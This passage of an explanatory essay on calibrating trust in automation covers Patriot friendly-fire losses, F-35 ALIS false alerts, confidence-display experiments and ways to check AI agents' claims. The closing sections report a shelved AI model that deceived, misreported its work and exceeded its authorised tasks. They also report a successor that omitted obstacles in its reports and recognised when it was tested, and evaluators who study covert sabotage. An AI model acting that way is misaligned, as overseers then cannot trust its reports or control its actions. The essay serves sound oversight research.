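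The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered the largely automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, even a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would make about two false missile classifications alongside nine correct ones. If it mistook one in 4,500, about half of its missile classifications would be false.

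The actual record came close to the first figure. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. An 82% success rate would still have misled the crew that shot down the Tornado, because all nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles and none involved an anti-radiation missile, which is what the system reported to that crew.

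Hawley's team investigated the losses at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence, who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". They found that the Patriot had misclassified aircraft in earlier tests, but that the Army had not told crews this in training. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Pilots, by contrast, were afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to friendly aircraft, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed part of a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

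Trust in the system explains the second loss less well. By then, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so units kept their launchers on standby. As Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars*, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

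His commanders had already stopped taking the Patriot's classifications at face value, but their precaution failed because he misjudged what the system would do next. A more accurate confidence figure beside the false track might have made him hesitate, but he still would not have known that "ready" meant the system would fire. The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly agree to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

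*Machine Failing* mostly blames the way the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Operators could test the system only when it was nearly finished, too late to change its basic design. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably have prevented few losses, since they would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. The Tornado may be an exception. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the operators had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting would have put their lives at risk if the missile was real, and their training had given them no reason to take that risk.

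The crew's trust in the system therefore contributed to the first loss, but the Army had largely taught them that trust. In the terms that Baltes and colleagues borrow from philosophy, the crew had some justification for their trust, but it was not well-grounded. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what their training and commanders had encouraged. He later reported that the Army had accepted that the Patriot is not always right and had begun teaching crews to question its classifications. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially in situations that operators had not trained for.

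### Aircraft that report their own faults

Military aircraft have long had built-in tests that check components and report faults. A pilot or mechanic who receives a report has to decide whether the fault is real. On the F-35 fighter, reports about an aircraft's condition also pass through a maintenance and logistics system called ALIS, which can signal that an aircraft should not fly.

The GAO, the US government's audit office, visited five F-35 sites for a report published in March 2020. Staff at all five said the electronic records for parts were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. As a result, ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system, signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground when mechanics knew that the parts were correctly installed and safe. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted the risk and flew those aircraft anyway. At one site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, record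 problems ranged from none to 400 a week. These false alarms came from bad records, so they are little evidence of how accurate the aircraft's own sensors were.

The only overall false-alarm figure is second-hand. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, Michael Turner, a congressman who had visited maintainers at a Florida air base, gave the system's false-positive rate as 80%. He may have meant that four in five alerts were false, or that four in five healthy aircraft set off an alert. On the first reading, an alert leaves a 20% chance of a real fault, so grounding the aircraft is the better choice if flying with the fault would be more than four times as bad as losing the flight. Losing a flight may be much worse in war, which could justify one commander's statement that his squadron would fly despite missing or incorrect data.

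Mechanics could judge alerts individually because they often knew which parts they had fitted. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* describes crews who kept a separate database on their laptops to check what ALIS reported. Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says* reports that crews at one base spent an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year recording by hand what the system should have recorded automatically, roughly the work of three to five full-time employees.

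People sometimes accepted a false alert. Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* reports that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found the military had grounded aircraft that ALIS wrongly listed as unfit. In the F-35 case, then, people both under-relied on aircraft that could have flown and justifiably rejected a machine's report. Parasuraman and Riley expected people to neglect automation that gave too many false alarms, but these mechanics also built a second source of evidence.

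The case doesn't show how often the squadron leaders were right, because the GAO reported what staff believed about their aircraft and gave no inspection results for the overruled alerts. It also found that the Defense Department had no process for measuring ALIS's performance, so nobody could calculate how much to trust an alert. Any such estimate would also have needed regular updating, because the software had gone through at least 27 versions and one patch had filtered out some of the false alarms.

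A squadron that has learned to fly after most alerts could miss a real one. If 80% of alerts are false and mechanics correctly identify 90% of the false ones, then in 100 alerts they would clear 72 healthy aircraft. If they also dismissed 10% of the 20 real faults, two unfit aircraft would fly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the faults. The squadron would need to inspect some of the aircraft it cleared to know that two were unfit, rather than ten.

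### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

Soldiers in a 2020 field trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, had the opposite attitude from the Patriot crews. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside another vehicle during live firing, with an operator and a gunner for each robotic vehicle. Even after training in simulation and then on the real vehicles, the soldiers did many tasks by hand that the system could have done.

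On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average and their autonomous abilities at 1.4. Gunners gave higher ratings of 3.5 and 2.0. Soldiers said afterwards that they worried about safety and reliability, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the systems did not make their faults clear enough. A soldier who doesn't know why a vehicle stopped can't tell whether the problem affects the next task, so one unexplained fault may lower trust in everything the vehicle does.

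These soldiers may have been right to be cautious. Many features were still under development, the displays had technical problems, and safety rules limited the vehicles' speed in autonomous mode, so driving by hand could have been faster as well as safer. The crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 firing exercises, but they did much of the work themselves, and nobody ran the same exercises with soldiers required to use the autonomy, so the scores don't show how well it would have performed.

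The gunners considered the autonomous driving poor, although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues think the gunners may have picked up this view from the operators. The trial involved only 12 soldiers from one platoon, eight of them in the robotic vehicles' crews. It is evidence that soldiers can distrust a machine after substantial training on it. Because the researchers did not vary what the vehicles reported about themselves, it is not evidence that clearer fault reports would have changed the soldiers' minds.

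### Judging decisions by their outcome

Petrov is famous because the alarm was false, and the Patriot crews because the aircraft were friendly. If the attack had been real and Petrov had dismissed it for the same reasons, he would have a very different reputation. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not stopping the interceptor after launch, because the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

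Good outcomes can also mislead people. Hawley writes that during the 1991 Gulf War there were anecdotal reports of Patriots in automatic mode nearly engaging friendly aircraft. No aircraft was lost, and the Army came home more confident in the automatic mode, although the near misses were evidence against it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this use of automation. An investigator of the 2003 losses later said the paper had predicted everything that happened, but Hawley thinks specialists can predict only the kinds of error people will make with automation, and are very poor at predicting when or how often they will occur.

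Accident inquiries have the same limit. Suppose crews accept a machine's classification without checking it in 1,000 engagements, and friendly airmen die in two of them. Investigators would find that the crews in those two engagements hadn't checked, but neither had the crews in the other 998. To learn whether trust raised the risk, investigators would need to know how often crews who did check shot down a friendly aircraft, and how often they let a real missile through while checking.

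## Ways of checking a claim before acting on it

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information beyond what the Patriot displayed. An operator with more time or better preparation can do more than accept or ignore a machine's report. She can look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. Designers can also change what the report contains and when it appears.

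### A display that follows the situation

The pilots who flew better through ice had a display that changed with conditions. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) reports that it showed both the aid's current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time. The trend is useful because the same confidence level can call for different decisions. A robot at 60% that was at 90% a minute ago may be heading into worse terrain, while one that has risen from 30% may have just left it.

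Taylor's slides describe a similar display for fighter pilots, which his team tested in virtual reality. Software flies the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot does other tasks, and the pilot can take over at any time. The display shows whether the software judges the aircraft to be attacking or defending. It also shows the aircraft's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which a separate program estimates from past performance in similar situations. Pilots found the attacking-or-defending indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when defending. The chance of winning was hard to compute. Taylor concluded that this estimate had to be reliable to be useful, and that it should probably combine the software's self-assessment with an outside one. The slides report pilots' opinions but don't measure whether the display improved their decisions.

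The software revised its assessments faster than a pilot could read them, so the display had to change more slowly. As a result, the display lags when conditions change suddenly. If it averages the last ten seconds and the software's estimate drops from 80% to 20%, the pilot still sees 62% three seconds later.

### Prompts that appear only when needed

People can also ignore a display that is always visible. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and examining a photograph themselves. The drone was correct 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its reliability. The researchers told participants that people were correct about 75% of the time.

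In four of the five groups, people who chose automatic inspection during the storm also got a prompt if they had chosen it at least once at the previous two checkpoints. The table covers the 116 people who got far enough along the route. Another 78 failed, mostly because they steered the drone off course.

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
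|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the falling indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. It was the only prompt that mentioned the choice participants were making, which may be why it worked better than a general warning.

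The differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as expected from how often each group inspected by hand. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time. Doing 22% of inspections by hand should therefore give about 58% accuracy overall, and doing 63% by hand should give about 73%. The group with the written message was also significantly better than the group without a prompt at telling roads with potholes from roads without.

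Every prompt in the experiment was good advice, because the researchers controlled the weather and knew when the drone had become unreliable. Participants may have followed the prompts without learning anything about the drone. A real system would have to estimate both its own chance of success and the operator's. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if the prompts were often wrong.

In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to predict when an AI's confidence figure would be worth showing. Their participants transcribed distorted characters from 60 images and could hand any image to an AI that was right half the time. The researchers used the choices of 151 earlier participants to train a model to predict how likely a person was to hand over the next image, with and without seeing the AI's confidence. The system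 showed the figure if showing it would bring that likelihood sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success.

For one image, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The model predicted a 66% chance that the participant would hand the image to the AI if he saw its confidence, and a 35% chance if he did not. Showing the confidence would cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and his chance of relying on it from 50 points to about 20, so the system showed it, and he correctly chose the AI. When confidence figures appeared at random times, people chose worse when they saw fewer of them. Among the 52 people for whom the model selected which figures to show, showing fewer made little difference.

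The method failed for a participant who had just seen the AI make three errors in a row. The model still predicted a 96% chance that he would hand the AI the next image it could solve, so no figure appeared, and he did it himself. The researchers suspect the model had learned to predict reliance whenever an image had a blue background.

The method's target is also questionable. If an AI has a 70% chance of success on each image in a set and the person has a 60% chance, the person should hand over all of them, which gives 70% accuracy. The method aims for the person to hand over only 70% of them, which gives 67%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method leaves out the person's own ability.

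### Modelling the operator's trust

A closed-loop system estimates its own ability and the operator's trust, and uses these estimates to decide when to request help. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, 2025) tested one with 16 engineers and scientists from their own company. Each participant worked through 50 images with each of two image classifiers, both right 80% of the time. For each image, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over and label the image.

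One classifier based its requests on the probability it gave its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a separate network trained to predict the classifier's errors. The table gives averages for the first eight participants.

| Source of confidence | Unneeded takeovers | Errors left uncorrected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 9.4 | 4.8 | 90% |
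| Trained self-assessment | 4.1 | 2.4 | 95% |

Since each classifier made ten errors in 50 images, participants took over about 15 times with the first and 12 times with the second. With the second, they did less work and corrected more errors because the requests came at better moments, and their reported trust was 34% higher. The second round of eight people produced similar results.

Both classifiers used the same closed loop, so comparing them gives evidence for better self-assessment, not for modelling trust. The first version of the loop could even encourage over-reliance. If a participant ignored a request for help, the system lowered the confidence level at which it would make the next one. An operator who ignored requests because they trusted the machine too much would therefore get fewer of them. The images were also clear and easy to label, and all the participants had experience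 with AI.

Warmsley and colleagues warn that unreliable cues can make people's trust less accurate, citing work by Yeh and Wickens (2001). Suppose a robot would fail on 20 of 100 crossings, and a prompt to take over appears before 10 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. If the operator obeys every prompt, she drives 40 crossings the robot would have completed, and the robot still fails 10 times. She may also take the absence of a prompt as reassurance, although the robot fails on 20% of those crossings, the same as its overall rate. If she learns to ignore the prompts, she may keep ignoring them after the designers improve them.

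### Inspecting the result

Once a job is finished, the operator can check the work itself. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and engineering practice, gives an example in which four models made 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. Jarmak's procedure gives an agent's report a limited role:

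1. When the agent reports that it has finished, the software records the attempt as "outcome ready", which means only that there is something to check.
2. A separate process runs the checks and records which version of the work it tested, with which version of the tests and in which environment.
3. If the work fails, the agent submits a new version, which needs a verdict of its own.
4. The job counts as complete only after independent evidence confirms the result. A rejection must actually stop the change from going ahead.

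The agent that sent its changes to the wrong copy of a project and reported "Done" had passed its tests, but the tests did not show that the code had reached the right place. Someone applying Jarmak's procedure would also have to check the destination. Further checks are also needed when the existing ones cover too little, like the two practice cases in the *AgentSWE* experiment. Telling a model to look for bugs before it rates a solution uses fewer resources than running tests, but the rating is still another self-report.

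Inspection takes time. Jarmak writes for large organisations where the full tests are too slow to run on every change and reviewers were scarce even before agents. A complete inspection of physical work can take as long as the work itself. If a robot reports that 50 rooms are empty and rescuers search them all again, the robot has saved them little time.

Searching a random sample of rooms takes less work than searching all of them, and it can help rescuers decide whether to keep using the robot. Suppose the robot is wrong about five of the 50 rooms. If rescuers search ten rooms at random, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one error, which would give them reason not to trust the other reports. But on average they would find only one of the five mistaken rooms, so a sample can't replace a full search when every room matters.

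### Keeping score

An operator can use a record of past claims to correct the next one. Each entry needs to include the machine's exact claim, the conditions, the software version and the outcome. Someone has to establish the outcome independently of the machine, because a record based on the machine's own reports would repeat its false claims. The table shows an imaginary record of 100 jobs.

| Stated confidence | Jobs | Successes | Share that succeeded |
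|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The machine's stated confidence is too high at every level. Its Brier score is 0.262 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.248 from giving the base rate of 54% every time. If the operator replaces each figure with the share of jobs that succeeded at that level, the score improves to 0.212. If she completes 60% of such jobs by hand, she should use the machine only when its stated confidence is 90%. If she took its figures at face value, she would also use it at 70% and lose three more jobs in 30.

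These corrections would work slightly less well on new jobs, because she calculated them from the jobs she tested them on. The record is also short. After 35 successes in 50 jobs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, so she can't be sure that the machine beats her even at its highest level.

A useful record takes longer to build when failures are rare. Jarmak gives the example of testing an automatic grader of an agent's work. If 2% of the work is defective, a random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 deliberately collected defective items, each miss changes the rate by only 2.5 points, though the results then need reweighting to reflect ordinary work. An operator could likewise test a robot's reports on a course with many known hazards, as long as she didn't mistake the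 failure rate there for the rate in the field.

### Widening a system's tasks

An operator who never lets a machine act after it reports "not ready" will have no outcomes to check those reports against. Engineers can fill part of that gap by letting a system make decisions without carrying them out. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators introduced AEGIS, which plans scientific observations, in this way. They gave it more and more of the planning and built up confidence in it before they allowed it to act on a plan. The method carries little risk, but it tests only the decision, so it would not show whether a robot would slip on the sensible route it chose.

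Hobbs and colleagues, from US space agencies and research centres, propose two nine-level scales. The first rates how mature a system is, from an idea without any code to proven operation on several missions. The second rates trust in the system by who has found its performance acceptable and understandable, starting with the designer, then testers, then operators in simulation and in real operations. Level 8 requires operators to have seen the system in conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators. High trust in an immature system can lead to over-reliance, and low trust in a mature one can lead to under-reliance.

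No level on either scale depends on a system's claim to be ready. However, people's acceptance doesn't prove that a system is fit. Patriot crews accepted their system without knowing about its errors in tests. The requirement for experience of known errors would have exposed this gap. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate their scales with a hypothetical docking mission and give no evidence that projects using them have fewer accidents.

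Engineers can also test a manoeuvre in stages so that they don't face all its risks at once. Before two spacecraft fly close together, they can simulate both, then fly one real spacecraft with a simulated partner. Next, they can fly two real ones 50 kilometres apart while the software treats the distance as one kilometre, so a mistake would not cause a collision. In field trials in Chile's Atacama Desert, a European Space Agency team watched a rover perform as expected for several days before giving it more complex tasks.

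Jarmak applies a similar rule to coding agents. An agent gains authority one step at a time within each class of action, and evidence from one class does not count towards another. An agent that has edited documentation without error for months would still need approval to change a database. This rule prevents the mistake people made in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, where their confidence in an AI carried over from one kind of task to the next.

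The main drawback is the time each stage takes. If each crossing takes 20 minutes, an operator needs about ten hours without a failure to be 95% sure that a robot fails on fewer than one in ten crossings, and about 100 hours for one in 100. A new version of the software may make some of that evidence obsolete. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need to qualify a spacecraft's design only once if it doesn't change, but developers of language models may release a new version every few weeks.

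### When there is no time

Some checks are worth the time even in a hurry. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take ten seconds and a manual one 15, with another ten to reach the next checkpoint. On those figures, people in the storm would get about 2.1 correct results a minute by hand and 1.5 by relying on the drone, even though manual inspections took longer. In good weather the drone was better, at 2.7 a minute compared with 1.9. But participants had 510 seconds for 22 checkpoints, and inspecting them all by hand would have taken 550, so they needed to save their manual checks for the storm.

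A check is too slow if its result would arrive after the decision, or if the delay would do more harm than the error it might prevent. The rescue robot's simulations would have used up most of a one-minute task but would take only a small part of a twenty-minute search. An operator who knows she will have no time to check could use a record like the one above to decide beforehand to send the robot only at 90% and drive by hand otherwise.

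Automatic checks are faster. NASA's Curiosity rover checks its own condition eight times a second as it drives and stops if, for example, it tilts too far. Stopping works because a stationary rover is usually safe and its operators can take their time. A pilot in a dogfight can't stop and wait, and the Patriot crew believed that holding fire could kill them. When a machine can't safely pause, most of the checking has to happen before the operation begins.

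### How developers decide to release a model

Most people who use an AI system for everyday work will not run trials or keep a record, so they depend on checks its developer made before release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the overstepping and the way the model communicated about its work as reasons for the decision.

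OpenAI treated inaccurate self-reports as a reason to hold a model back, and it could identify them only by comparing the model's account with what the model had done. But OpenAI's published reasons for holding the model back include no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how accurate a model's reports must be for OpenAI to release it.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6 Astra was the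 last released model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new models report their work better than the shelved one. It does show that a developer can release a model even though one aspect of its self-reports has got worse.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its test results overstate its fitness. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes a later article in which OpenAI acknowledges this problem. OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests, which cover only known risks, with observation of real use and audits in which AI agents search for failures.

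People can confirm a failure that an AI auditor reports by examining what happened, without having to trust the auditor. If the auditor finds nothing, that result depends on its methods, access and resources. An auditor built on the same model as the system it audits may miss the same problems, as the coding models did when they rated their own solutions. And because auditors look for failures, the number they find doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

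Outside evaluators can check the developer as well as the model. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

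The evaluators will have access to material such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, but OpenAI keeps some control over what they publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, includes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

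Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI took about half that time to release a new model after shelving the previous one, so many people may be using a newer model by the time Apollo publishes its findings. The assessments also concern alignment and safeguards, so an accountant would learn little from even a favourable report about whether a model can prepare her accounts. She would still have to test it on accounts whose correct figures she already knows.
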